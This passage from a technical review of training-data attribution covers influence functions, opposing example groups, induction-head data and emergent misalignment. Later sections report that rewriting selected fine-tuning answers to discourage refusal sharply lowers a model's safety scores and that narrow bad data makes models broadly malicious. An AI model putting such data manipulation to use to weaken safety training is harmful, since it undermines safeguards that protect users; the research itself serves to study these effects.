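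These images came in pairs of groups that shared a conspicuous feature but had different labels. In one pair, both groups had a bright blue sky, but one showed planes and the other showed other things. Another pair was cars and trucks, which both have wheels and headlights. When the loss on one group rose, the loss on the other fell, and the next step reversed the change. The swings grew until they caused spikes in the overall training loss, then shrank.

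A program selected the images, but Rosenfeld and Risteski sorted them into groups by eye. They admit that "precise quantification is difficult", and they published unsorted selections from three kinds of network so that readers could judge. Their plots show 20 images per group, which is an arbitrary cutoff. They suggest that a program could group images by how their losses vary together over time. This would resemble a loss kernel that uses training steps instead of random changes to the weights.

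The groups also had much larger gradients than random images, and their losses curved much more along the sharpest direction of the training loss. The selection partly explains this, since images with large gradients tend to have large changes in loss.

Rosenfeld and Risteski found similar pairs in text when they trained GPT-2 on web pages. The token after a colon is often either "the" or a newline, and the losses on these two continuations swung in opposite directions. So did the losses on sentences that put a full stop before a closing quotation mark and those that put it after.

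Opposing examples need not look unusual to a person. A small network that learned a smooth curve from evenly spaced points also had two opposing groups, the points in a short interval and those on either side of it. Whether an example is an outlier therefore depends on the network's internal representation as well as the data.

### Why the losses swing

The classifier of a hundred blue skies shows the basic mechanism in a simple case. Its loss is lowest when it predicts a plane with probability 0.6. Gradient descent settles at a minimum only if the step size is below 2 divided by the curvature. The curvature here is 24, so the step size must be below about 0.083. With a step size of 0.085 and a starting probability of 0.5, the first step moves the probability to 0.7, the second moves it back to about 0.5, and it keeps jumping between the two.

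A jump from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the total loss on the 60 planes by 20.2 and raises the total loss on the other 40 images by 20.4. These changes almost cancel, so the total loss on all 100 images rises only from 69.3 to 69.6, and the overall loss curve hardly shows them.

In this classifier the curvature near the minimum is fixed, but in a deep network it can grow. Rosenfeld and Risteski explain the growth with an imagined direction in weight space, along which the network relies more and more on the rule "sky means plane". Early in training, the network quickly finds the best compromise between the planes and the other images. It then amplifies the signals that pass from its early layers to its later ones, including the sky signal as well as the useful ones. A small change in how the network uses the sky now changes its outputs a lot, so the loss curves more steeply. Once the curvature is too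 high for the step size, the weights bounce from side to side. Then either the network starts to rely less on the sky, or the weights jump to a different region.

They also analysed a two-layer linear network with the output $c\,(b^{\top}x + b_o^{\top}x_o)$. Here $x$ contains useful features, and $x_o$ is an opposing feature that appears in only a small fraction of examples. It is equally often positive and negative, and the target depends only on its size, so a linear network does best to ignore it and set $b_o$ to zero. A step of size $\eta$ changes $b_o$ to

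$$b_o\,(1 - \eta\,\alpha\,c^2)$$

where $\alpha$ measures the strength of the opposing feature. With $\alpha = 10$ and $\eta = 0.05$, each step halves $b_o$ when $c^2$ is 1. But the network has to increase $c$ to fit the useful features, and when $c^2$ reaches 5, each step reverses the sign of $b_o$ and makes it 1.5 times as large.

Rosenfeld and Risteski prove that, if the opposing feature is strong enough, the sharpness (the largest curvature in any direction) first falls and then rises. Their proof covers gradient descent with infinitely small steps, which never oscillates. They show the oscillation in simulations.

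### How opposition could preserve a crude feature

A network with random weights can't distinguish a bird from a plane, but it can detect a lot of blue. According to Rosenfeld and Risteski, this is why crude features persist in opposing groups. Training suppresses variation in the images that is unrelated to the labels. The sky helps predict the label, so relying on it lowers the average loss, even though it raises the loss on some images. Gradient descent therefore keeps the sky feature, and may strengthen it, until the network has learned a better one.

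They suggest that the swings eventually help weaken the feature. After a step that favours the planes, the other images have a higher loss and therefore larger gradients, so they influence the next step more and push the network away from relying on the sky.

To isolate the feature, Rosenfeld and Risteski showed the ResNet a solid sky-coloured square at each stage of training. Its predictions soon settled and then began to swing, mostly towards and away from "plane". The size of the network's internal representation of the square grew rapidly at first and then slowly declined. The decline was smaller in VGG-11, an 11-layer image classifier. When they trained VGG-11 with steps small enough to avoid the swings, the representation kept growing.

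The network's response to the coloured square is better evidence than the loss curves, because the square contains only the feature. It supports the idea that the network learns a crude feature early and that oscillation later weakens it. But the linear analysis doesn't support the claim that opposition keeps the network from losing the feature, because the opposing feature in that model is never useful. Rosenfeld and Risteski acknowledge that the model leaves out partly useful signals. A direct test would remove the sky images that show no planes, retrain the network, and check whether its response to the square still rises and falls in the same way.

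If this explanation is right, two groups oppose each other while the network uses one feature for both and has no better feature to separate them. Similarly, in the family-tree network, dog harmed sparrow most just before the network learned to distinguish mammals from birds.

Rosenfeld and Risteski also conjecture that opposing groups cause the "edge of stability", a pattern Cohen and colleagues described in 2021 in which sharpness rises to about the limit set by the step size and the loss then falls unevenly. The groups' swings coincide with spikes in the overall loss, but this timing alone can't establish the cause. Whenever the weights bounce along a sharp direction, the images most sensitive to that direction will show the largest swings, whatever made it sharp.

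The swings also appeared in VGG-11, a small vision transformer and small fully connected networks, although the groups and their order differed. In ordinary training with random batches of 128 images, the paired groups still swung, but not at every step, and they sometimes moved in the same direction. Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight, quickly ended the swings in the ResNet. The large, regular swings therefore come partly from full-batch gradient descent, even if the opposition between the groups does not.

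### Zero-sum learning in language models

Opposing groups of outliers are a small part of the data. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) measured opposition across all the tokens in a sample of text. They trained language models with 14 million to 472 million parameters and found that progress slowed abruptly early in training. The slowdown came near step 5,900 in the smallest model, at a loss of 4.05, and near step 4,600 in the largest, at a loss of 3.16.

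Progress can slow because the losses on individual tokens change less, or because rises on some tokens offset falls on others. To separate the two, Mircea and colleagues defined destructive interference as

$$D = 1 - \frac{\left|\sum_i \Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i \left|\Delta\ell_i\right|}$$

where $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in the loss on token $i$ between two points in training. $D$ is 0 if all the losses move in the same direction and 1 if the rises and falls cancel completely. For the jump from 0.5 to 0.7 in the sky classifier, it is 0.994. The size of the change in the average loss is then exactly $M(1-D)$, where $M$ is the average size of the changes in individual losses.

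As progress slowed, $M$ fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would slow progress by a factor of 1.5, and $D$ rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which alone would slow it by a factor of 10. Mircea and colleagues call this state zero-sum learning because the model improves on some tokens at the expense of others.

The measurements show convincingly that the losses on individual tokens kept changing a lot while the average barely moved, but they are weaker evidence of a conflict over features. If the losses on a million tokens each rose or fell by 1 at random, $D$ would be about 0.999 even though no two tokens were competing. Some of the measured interference may be fluctuation of this kind, since $D$ was lower when Mircea and colleagues compared points further apart in training. Their main figures reduce this problem by comparing each step with the one twice as far into training.

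They also measured how strongly the gradients of different tokens opposed each other, weight by weight. This opposition was already high at the start and peaked as progress slowed. Computing a separate gradient for every token takes too much compute in large models, so they used an approximation. In models of up to 144 million parameters, the true gradients followed the same pattern but opposed each other even more than the approximate ones. Some opposition is unavoidable, because gradients cancel completely at any minimum.

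Two examples' losses can move in opposite directions even when training on either example would help the other. Suppose that two tokens have the gradients (1, 2) and (−1, 2). A step along the first axis raises one loss and lowers the other, but the dot product of the gradients is +3, so a training step on either token would help the other. Rosenfeld and Risteski selected their image groups by changes in loss, so those groups may not have opposing gradients. Mircea and colleagues separated the two effects in some of their models and found that opposing gradients accounted for most of the interference.

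Their results count against the explanation that progress slowed because the weights were overshooting in ever sharper valleys, since sharpness peaked before the slowdown and then fell. This suggests that examples can oppose each other for long periods without the bouncing that Rosenfeld and Risteski describe. It doesn't refute the account of the ResNet, because Mircea and colleagues measured curvature along the direction of each update, not the largest curvature in any direction, and they trained language models on batches of text.

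Larger models had less interference between token losses after the slowdown, even though their gradients opposed each other more when averaged over all the weights. They had more individual weights with little opposition, which Mircea and colleagues suggest gives them more directions in which many tokens can improve together. So two kinds of text that compete in a small model may not compete in a large one, because opposition depends on the model as well as the data.

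### Cancellation and the choice of layer

Influence scores also involve a sum over parameters, with one term for each weight. To save computation, researchers often include only the weights of the last layer. Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argued that this is a bad choice. They worked with TracIn, a method from 2020 that multiplies the gradients of two examples at several saved checkpoints and adds up the results:

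$$\text{TracIn}(i,j) = \sum_c \eta_c\, g_i(w_c)^{\top} g_j(w_c)$$

Here $w_c$ are the weights at checkpoint $c$ and $\eta_c$ is the learning rate. (Yeh and colleagues put a minus sign in front, which this version leaves out so that positive scores are helpful.)

Yeh and colleagues argue that some weights can make it harder to tell which examples mattered. Almost every example pushes on these weights, but in conflicting directions, so the pushes cancel in the sum over examples and the weights hardly move during training. Such a weight can still contribute a large term to every individual score. Yeh and colleagues measured this with a cancellation ratio, the total size of the individual gradients divided by how far the weights moved.

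In a small network that sorted news articles into four topics, the ratio was 16,789 for the 102 bias parameters (constants that the network adds regardless of the input) and 2,555 for the other weights. The two sets had similar total gradients, but the biases moved much less. The table compares the layers, excluding biases. The last two columns give the average change in the network's output for the correct topic after retraining without the examples that TracIn scored as most helpful or most harmful. If the scores are good, the output should fall a lot when the helpful examples are removed and rise a lot when the harmful ones are.

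| Layer used for the scores | Cancellation ratio | Helpful examples removed | Harmful examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

The later layers did much worse, but four layers of one small network are little evidence that cancellation was the reason. The average cosine between the gradients of two examples also rose from 0.035 in the first layer to 0.23 in the last, which fits that explanation poorly because gradients that agree on average tend to add up rather than cancel.

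The advantage of the first layer also appeared in larger language models that Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned as classifiers. Removing comments that the scores rated as helpful for detecting toxic language had an average effect of −0.100 when the scores used the word embeddings and −0.013 when they used the last layer. They limit their conclusion to models trained as a whole to produce a single classification, and say it may not hold for models that generate text.

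In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) dispute both the ranking of the layers and the cancellation ratio. They offer a theorem showing that including a weight can widen the gap between the scores of a mislabeled training example and a correctly labeled one, even if the two examples' gradients cancel almost completely on that weight.

For example, suppose the mislabelled example has the gradient (1, 1) and the correct one (−0.5, −1), so they cancel on the second weight. For a validation example with the gradient (1, 0.5), including the second weight increases the gap between their scores from 1.5 to 2.5. But for a validation example with the gradient (1, −0.5), including it reduces the gap from 1.5 to 0.5.

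The theorem establishes only that some validation example of the first kind exists, and its proof assumes that the two weights' gradients agree in sign on at least some validation examples. Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that the opposite case also occurs. So the theorem refutes a universal rule against including weights with high cancellation, but it doesn't show that including them usually helps.

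Their experiments matter more. They fine-tuned four language models, with 355 million to 7 billion parameters, on eight language tasks with 20% of the training examples mislabelled. They then removed the 30% of examples with the most harmful scores, retrained and measured accuracy, using ten random seeds for each set-up. In the three models for which they report it, the rank correlation between a layer group's cancellation ratio and the final accuracy was between −0.3 and 0.3. Early or middle attention layers usually gave the best scores, except in the smallest model, where later ones often did better. The final classification layer was usually among the worst, as Yeh and colleagues had found.

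The method of combining scores mattered as much as the choice of layer. For the classification layer of Mistral 7B, the largest model, average TracIn scores beat other methods in only 27% of comparisons. When Vitel and Chhabra instead had each validation example vote for the training examples most harmful to it, the win rate for the same layer rose to 75%. Cancellation within the layer can't explain the difference, because the layer and its gradients were the same in both cases.

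Yeh and colleagues removed a few examples to change individual predictions, while Vitel and Chhabra removed almost a third of the data to improve overall accuracy. Vitel and Chhabra also kept the word embeddings fixed during training, which makes their comparison less fair to the first layer. When they averaged the scores, the first layer still gave the best TracIn results in their smallest model, but with Llama-3.2 1B, none of the averaged scores beat removing examples at random. The cancellation ratio looks like a poor general guide to choosing a layer, but no single layer is best for every model and purpose.

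The choice of layer also affects any map made from the scores. In the word embedding layer, two texts can influence each other only through tokens they share, so a map would group texts partly by vocabulary. Vitel and Chhabra found that neighbouring layers gave similar scores, while scores from early, middle and late layers correlated only weakly. A pattern found in one layer therefore needs checking in others before anyone attributes it to the whole network.

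### Early help and late harm

TracIn also sums influence over training time, so an example's early help and later harm can cancel out. In the family-tree network, for instance, dog helps sparrow early in training and harms it later.

Someone deciding whether to delete an example may need to know its net effect on the final network. TracIn only approximates this effect, because it ignores what later training does to earlier changes. Suppose that raising a certain weight by 1 lowers the target's loss by 1. An early step on an example raises the weight by 1, later training undoes half of that change, and a final step on the example lowers the weight by 1. TracIn adds +1 and −1 and gets zero. But the example was harmful, because it left the weight 0.5 lower and so raised the target's loss.

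Unrolled differentiation avoids this error by following the effect of a change in an example's weight through every later step. MAGIC does this exactly. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduced SOURCE, an approximation that needs less computation. SOURCE divides training into segments and treats the gradients and curvature within each as stationary, which gives each segment a formula similar to the classical influence function. The paper reports that SOURCE did especially well when a network had not converged or had trained in several stages. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that SOURCE also assumes that the gradients and curvature within a segment are independent of each other.

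Anyone studying how a network learned should still look at the contributions from different periods separately. SOURCE makes this fairly easy because it already divides training into segments, but if a contribution changes sign within a segment, averaging over that segment would hide the change.

### Telling competition from wrong labels and noise

Suppose an influence matrix shows that training on a photograph of a plane worsens the model's prediction on a photograph of a bird, and both have a blue sky. The two photographs may push the model to associate the sky with different labels, one of them may be mislabeled, or the influence score may be an estimation error. The following checks can help distinguish these explanations.

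| Check | Competition over the sky | Wrong label | Estimation noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the estimate with new random seeds | The harm remains | The harm remains | The sign varies |
| Have people check both labels, correct any error and retrain | Both labels are right | The harm largely disappears or becomes help | No consistent change |
| Replace the sky in both photographs and retrain | The harm weakens | The harm mostly remains | No consistent change |

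Repeating the measurements should come first because it is the only check that needs no judgement about the images. The repeats should include new training runs as well as new estimates for the same network, since a real opposition in one run can be absent from the next. Testing groups of similar photographs is also better than testing a single pair, because averaging reduces noise. The estimates should come from several points in training, since classical influence scores become zero once a network fits its training data perfectly.

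Harmful scores alone don't identify wrong labels. In Vitel and Chhabra's experiments, many mislabelled examples were among the most harmful, but with some methods and layers others were among the most helpful. Researchers can test how well a method finds errors in a particular dataset by deliberately changing some labels, as Vitel and Chhabra did. Flagging 30% of the examples at random would catch about 30% of the wrong labels, so a useful method has to catch clearly more when it flags the same number.

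Replacing the sky is the most specific check for competition over a feature, but the edit must not introduce a new clue. If every plane gets a grey background and every bird a green one, the harm will disappear because the network can use the background to tell them apart. Giving both groups the same random mixture of backgrounds avoids this. If the harm remains, the photographs may be competing over another shared feature, such as the outline of wings.

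## Interventions on the data that influence picks out

A map of a network's training data can look sensible simply because the data have structure of their own, so changing the data is a harder test. If a pattern in the influence scores reflects how a network learns some feature, then removing data along that pattern should weaken the feature, adding more should strengthen it, and changing the same amount of random data should do neither. The best controls also match the selected data in obvious ways. If the selected text is repetitive, for instance, the control should be other repetitive text, because one could guess without influence scores that repetition teaches copying.

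### The data behind one attention head

Induction heads, the attention heads that copy repeated text, are a good target because researchers know how to measure them. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, asked which training text builds them. They kept the influence function but replaced the loss on a target example with a measure $f$ of how well one head does its job:

$$\text{influence}(i, \text{head}) = -\nabla f^{\top} H^{-1} g_i$$

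The gradients and the Hessian cover only the head's own weights. The minus sign is there because $f$, unlike a loss, is better when higher, so a positive score means that extra weight on example $i$ strengthens the head. For an induction head, $f$ measures how much the head's output raises the score of the correct next token in repeated sequences of random tokens.

Chen and colleagues trained four Pythia models, with 14 million to 160 million parameters, and scored every text sequence used in training while the head was forming. For the smallest model, that was 1,024,000 sequences from steps 1,000 to 1,999. They then retrained each model either without the top-scoring sequences, about 10% of the total (12% for the largest model), or with an extra copy of those sequences inserted at one point in training. They kept the other data in the same order.

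Removing the selected text delayed or weakened the induction head, and duplicating it made the head form sooner. Removing or inserting the same number of random sequences had little effect. Previous-token heads, which record the preceding token, showed the same pattern. Chen and colleagues present these effects as curves without giving their size.

The selected text was very repetitive. It included LaTeX, XML, computer code, database rows and repeated meaningless strings such as "Aczg". To check that the scores reflected more than repetition, the researchers built a stricter control that matched the selected text's repeated pairs and triples of tokens, its entropy and its subject area. This control strengthened the head less than the selected text did, so the scores contain some information that a count of repeated phrases would miss.

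In the smallest model, the text selected for one induction head overlapped heavily with the text selected for the others, and changing that text affected the other heads too. In the largest model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 while other heads grew stronger. Models seem to learn copying in general from this text, and in a larger network that function can apparently shift between heads.

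In total, helpful influence on the head outweighed harmful influence, and Chen and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why the head emerges. But these models were still training, so the scores did not have to sum to zero, and a positive total is mostly another way of saying that the head was getting stronger.

### Synthetic text and in-context learning

Chen and colleagues also tested the pattern without reusing the original text. They used the language model DeepSeek-V3 to describe the structure of the 2,000 highest-scoring sequences from the smallest model and to write programs that generate new text with that structure. They then inserted this text into the training of all four models and measured the induction score, the average attention the head gives to the correct earlier position.

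| Model | Synthetic sequences inserted | Baseline score | Score with synthetic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 100,000 | 0.432 | 0.485 |
| 31 million | 20,000 | 0.472 | 0.523 |
| 70 million | 20,000 | 0.304 | 0.352 |
| 160 million | 10,000 | 0.508 | 0.558 |

The gains are between 10% and 16%. Patterns from the largest model raised its own score by only 2.6%, less than patterns from the smallest model did. These results make it more likely that structure is responsible, rather than some accidental property of the original sequences. However, the table does not compare synthetic text with the same amount of random text, so extra training could account for part of the gain.

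Chen and colleagues also measured in-context learning, the ability to predict text better after seeing more of it, by comparing the loss on the 500th token with the average loss on the first 50. In-context learning improved when they duplicated the selected text and worsened when they removed it, matching the changes in the induction heads. They call this direct causal evidence that induction heads support in-context learning, but it is weaker than that because repetitive text could also teach other parts of the network to use long contexts. They acknowledge that hidden confounders remain possible. A cleaner test would be to add the text, switch off the induction heads, and check whether the improvement disappears.

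### When the data matter

The selected text changed how soon the heads formed much more than how strong they became, and induction scores eventually converged to similar levels with or without it. In the smallest model, the score rose even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the sequences during the formation period. Chen and colleagues describe the selected sequences as necessary, but these results show that a network can learn to copy without most of them. Ordinary text contains a lot of repetition, so the network can learn copying from other examples.

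High-scoring sequences were spread evenly through training, rather than concentrated around the moment when the head suddenly forms. When Chen and colleagues replaced those from steps 1,400 to 1,500 with others from earlier or later, the replacements still worked better than random sequences. The useful kind of text therefore stays much the same while the network changes.

In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, Lee and colleagues gave induction patterns more weight either as the induction heads began to form or before that. The later change sped up formation significantly more, which agrees with the critical periods they found by removing objects from the family-tree network for short intervals. Both runs favoured the same kind of text, so the general usefulness of induction text can't explain the difference. One plausible reason is that induction heads rely on previous-token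 heads, so extra training on copying may achieve little before those exist.

### Working backwards from a wanted change

Instead of ranking examples, Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, calculate how to reweight the data to produce a chosen change inside a network. They start from a table of susceptibilities, $\chi$, with a row for each component and a column for each piece of data. If $h$ lists the changes in weight, the components respond by $\chi h$. To get a wanted response $t$, they choose

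$$h = \chi^{\dagger} t$$

where $\chi^{\dagger}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $\chi$. When several reweightings would produce the same response, it gives the smallest one.

Suppose a head changes by 3 for each unit of extra weight on one kind of text and by 4 for each unit on another. Many combinations change the head by 1, including 0.25 units of the second kind alone. The pseudo-inverse gives the smallest such combination, 0.12 units of the first kind and 0.16 of the second, which has a length of 0.2 and changes the head by $3 \times 0.12 + 4 \times 0.16 = 1$.

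With many heads, the table splits into modes, each pairing a pattern of data with a pattern of heads. To change the heads along one pattern, the formula gives the amount of reweighting along the paired data pattern as the desired change divided by the mode's strength. One unit of change therefore takes half a unit of reweighting for a mode of strength 2 and ten units for a mode of strength 0.1. The formula assumes that the reweighting is small, so it is least reliable for the weakest modes.

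Wang and Murfet first tested this on the 3-million-parameter transformer from the maps of language models, using the second principal component, which separates induction tokens from word endings. They multiplied the loss on tokens at the induction end by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four networks at each setting.

A weight of 0 almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Weights of 2 and 4 made them form sooner and copy more strongly. Networks with normal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. In one network from each setting, the second component's share of the variance was 2.96% with normal weights and 0.98% with a weight of 0. Extra weight did not increase this share, which was 2.16% at a weight of 4.

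The effects went in the predicted directions, but Wang and Murfet report no control that reweights random tokens. Even that control would be fairly easy to beat, because the selected tokens complete phrases that appeared earlier, and giving them no weight in the loss leaves little training signal for copying. A better control would find repeated pairs of tokens with a simple text search and reweight those. If that worked equally well, the susceptibilities would have identified the right data but added little to what researchers already knew. Calculating the susceptibilities also took about 500 times as much computation as training the network.

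Wang and Murfet also ran two simpler experiments guided by the map instead of the formula. When they collapsed runs of spaces in the training data, the map's spacing fin disappeared. When they replaced half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50 brackets, a new fin of brackets appeared. However, they drew the second map using the altered text and did not show the original network's map of that text, so some of the new fin could come from the text and not from what the network had learned.

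### Choosing between two algorithms

The strongest experiment in *Patterning* used a small transformer trained to judge whether the brackets in a string were correctly nested. The training data left out strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order, such as "))((". A network could therefore get every training example right by either checking the nesting or counting brackets. Testing a network on the omitted strings shows which method it learned, because it will accept them if it counts and reject them if it checks nesting.

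Wang and Murfet aimed to change the local learning coefficient of each solution. This number, $\lambda$, measures how quickly the volume of suitable weights shrinks as the allowed loss gets smaller. A solution with a low $\lambda$ leaves more freedom in the weights. In Bayesian learning, if two solutions fit $n$ examples equally well, the odds in favour of the one with the lower $\lambda$ are roughly

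$$n^{\lambda_{\text{high}} - \lambda_{\text{low}}}$$

With 200,000 examples, a difference of 0.5 gives odds of about 450 to 1. Ordinary training isn't Bayesian learning, so whether it has the same preference is an empirical question.

The researchers measured how 1,024 training strings affected the coefficients of networks that used each method. The strings that most raised the coefficient of nesting relative to counting were often "almost nested", meaning they were correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. The strings at the other extreme were "almost equal", meaning their counts of opening and closing brackets differed by two, and they tended to have more closing than opening brackets at most points. They generated more strings of both types and used them to replace part of the training data.

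| Training data | Average accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

Each average comes from 100 networks. Every network learned to count when trained with more almost-nested strings, while more of them learned to check nesting when trained with more almost-equal strings. Both types of string are invalid under both rules, so the new data contained no information about which rule was correct. The opposite effects also partly make up for the lack of a random control, since replacing many strings with repeated synthetic ones would not obviously shift the two sets of networks in different directions.

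The explanation held for only one of the two datasets. As intended, the almost-nested strings raised the coefficient of the nesting solution and left that of the counting solution nearly unchanged. The almost-equal strings were supposed to raise the coefficient of counting, but they lowered both coefficients, and lowered that of nesting more. This still favoured nesting, though not in the way predicted. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change was too large for a formula that assumes small changes. The experiment is good evidence that such measurements can find data that affect what a network learns, but weaker evidence that they can predict the effect.

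### Attribution to a direction

Researchers often don't know which components to measure for broad behaviours such as giving malicious advice. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a direction in the network's activations that represents the behaviour. The target is the dot product $v^{\top}a(x)$, where $v$ is that direction and $a(x)$ is the activations on a test prompt. The influence function then uses the gradient of this dot product in place of the gradient of a test answer's loss.

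Computing influence for a direction that represents a concept, rather than for a single answer, can avoid distractions from the answer's wording. One model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and freedom of speech. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to training data about legal terms, tax relief and food. When influence was computed for an "evil" direction instead, the leading groups of training data concerned slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

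The main tests used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly more generally. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained objectionable opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. They ranked the examples by influence, retrained on selected parts of the data, and had another language model rate the results for evil from 0 to 100.

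Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially lowered the ratings of how malicious the model was. Training on only the top 10–20% could produce a more malicious model than training on the whole dataset. With insecure code, the model trained on the full dataset had a rating near 1, and the model trained on the selected examples had a rating about ten times as high. Kowal and colleagues found that their method separated harmful from harmless examples better than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets.

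Comparing the two ends of the ranking controls for the amount of data, but it does not show that the method identifies the bad examples that have the largest effect. Half of each dataset was deliberately bad, so any reliable detector of bad answers would select a subset with a high concentration of them. A random sample of bad examples, the same size as the selected subset, would be a more informative control.

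Calculating these scores takes a lot of computation, so Kowal and colleagues also derived faster approximations by replacing the inverse Hessian with the identity matrix and ignoring how weight changes alter the activations. This leaves the dot product of $v$ with the gradient of the loss at one layer. Projection difference replaces that gradient with the difference between the activations on the training answer and on the model's own answer. Vector filtering leaves out the model's own answer and uses only $v^{\top}a(x)$ on the training example.

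For 1,000 examples, the full method took 1,170 seconds, projection difference 142 and vector filtering 57. The two faster methods worked well when the training data resembled the behaviour under test, as with objectionable opinions, but were much less reliable otherwise. For the mathematics mistakes, vector filtering sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples. A method that only checks whether an example resembles evil text can miss a wrong sum, even if training on it makes a model worse.

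On a more realistic dataset of human-written conversations, vector filtering did best. Training on all the data raised a model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from 0.5 to about 2.3. Training on only the 5% that vector filtering ranked safest also gave a score of 67, but with an evil rating of 0.8. Some of the improvement could come from using less data, because evil ratings generally rose with the amount of training data and the main results don't include a random 5% for comparison.

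Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, use a linear model to predict when a language model refuses requests. They measure how each training example would change the linear model's coefficients, and report that retraining without examples that mainly affected unintended features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points. However, the linear model predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy on a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, barely above the 68.0% from always guessing the more common outcome, so it is doubtful that it reflects how the language model decides.

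### Reweighting fails where rewriting works

The most direct evidence against these methods comes from fine-tuning. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2025) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests. It attributes this to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and the fact that changes in a model's weights need not correspond to changes in its behaviour.

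In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether influence functions select the wrong examples or whether changing the weight of the selected examples is a poor way to use them. All three researchers who wrote *Mechanistic Data Attribution* are among the paper's four authors. The team fine-tuned four language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and studied abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer.

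They selected the 2.5% of training examples with the most helpful influence on abstention and the 2.5% with the most harmful. In separate runs, they deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the answers to encourage or discourage abstention. For comparison, they made the same changes to random examples. Every run started from the same model and used the same data order.

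Deleting the examples that influence picks out, or doubling their weight, had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Trying other weights didn't reveal a consistent relation between weight and effect. Rewriting the examples' answers changed abstention in the intended direction in all four models, and by substantially more than rewriting randomly chosen answers did.

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model. The table gives the model's scores on requests that try to get around safety training, where higher scores are safer. The model trained on the unmodified data scored 0.792.

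| Change to the selected data | Most helpful | Most harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the weight | 0.779 | 0.784 | 0.793 |
| Delete | 0.784 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Rewrite to encourage refusal | 0.880 | 0.831 | 0.795 |
| Rewrite to discourage refusal | 0.334 | 0.471 | 0.346 |

Deleting the most harmful examples gave exactly the same score as deleting the most helpful ones, although the first should have made the model safer and the second less safe if the signs of the influence scores were right. Rewriting answers to encourage refusal worked much better on the selected examples than on random ones. But when the new answers discouraged refusal, random examples lowered the score nearly as much as the most helpful ones and more than the most harmful ones. The selection mattered more on HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, where discouraging refusal lowered the score from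 0.841 to 0.416 with the most helpful examples and to 0.631 with random ones.

Rewriting the most helpful examples to encourage refusal made the model safer, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. Its score on a test of such mistakes fell from 0.516 to 0.252. With random examples, the score was 0.504.

Rewriting a training example can have a large effect even when deleting it has almost none. Suppose 99 of the blue-sky classifier's 100 images contain a plane, so it predicts a plane with probability 0.99. Deleting one plane image changes the probability to 98/99, a fall of about 0.0001. Relabelling that image as "no plane" changes it to 98/100, a fall of 0.01, which is about a hundred times larger. Deletion has little effect because many other images provide the same evidence, whereas relabelling adds evidence against it. Rewriting a randomly chosen example could also have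 a large effect, so experiments that rewrite influential examples need a comparison with rewriting random ones.

In the abstention experiment, the examples at both ends of the ranking were more closely associated than average with a direction in the model's activations that represents unanswerable questions. One helpful example was a refusal to give a social security number for a fictional character, and one harmful example was a vague comparison given in answer to a question about obscure music. Helpful and harmful examples seem to involve the same feature but train the model to respond to it differently, like the blue skies with and without planes. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the harmful answers as abstentions, the influence scores of those examples changed from harmful to helpful.

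They also tried selecting the examples most closely associated with that direction, without using influence. This worked about as well as influence for discouraging abstention but much less well for encouraging it, probably because many of the answers already abstained. Influence functions had larger and longer-lasting effects than TRAK and the other selection methods they tested.

These results give mixed support to the claim that influence reveals how a network organises its data. The scores found examples related to a behaviour, including some where a different answer would matter. But the scores are meant to predict the effect of giving existing examples more or less weight, and the experiments did not confirm those predictions. In particular, removing examples that were scored as harmful did not reliably help.

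The contrast with *Mechanistic Data Attribution* could have several causes. That paper's experiments changed about 10% of the data instead of 2.5%, and they targeted one head as it formed during pre-training. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already has many of its abilities, and abstention probably depends on many components. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time.
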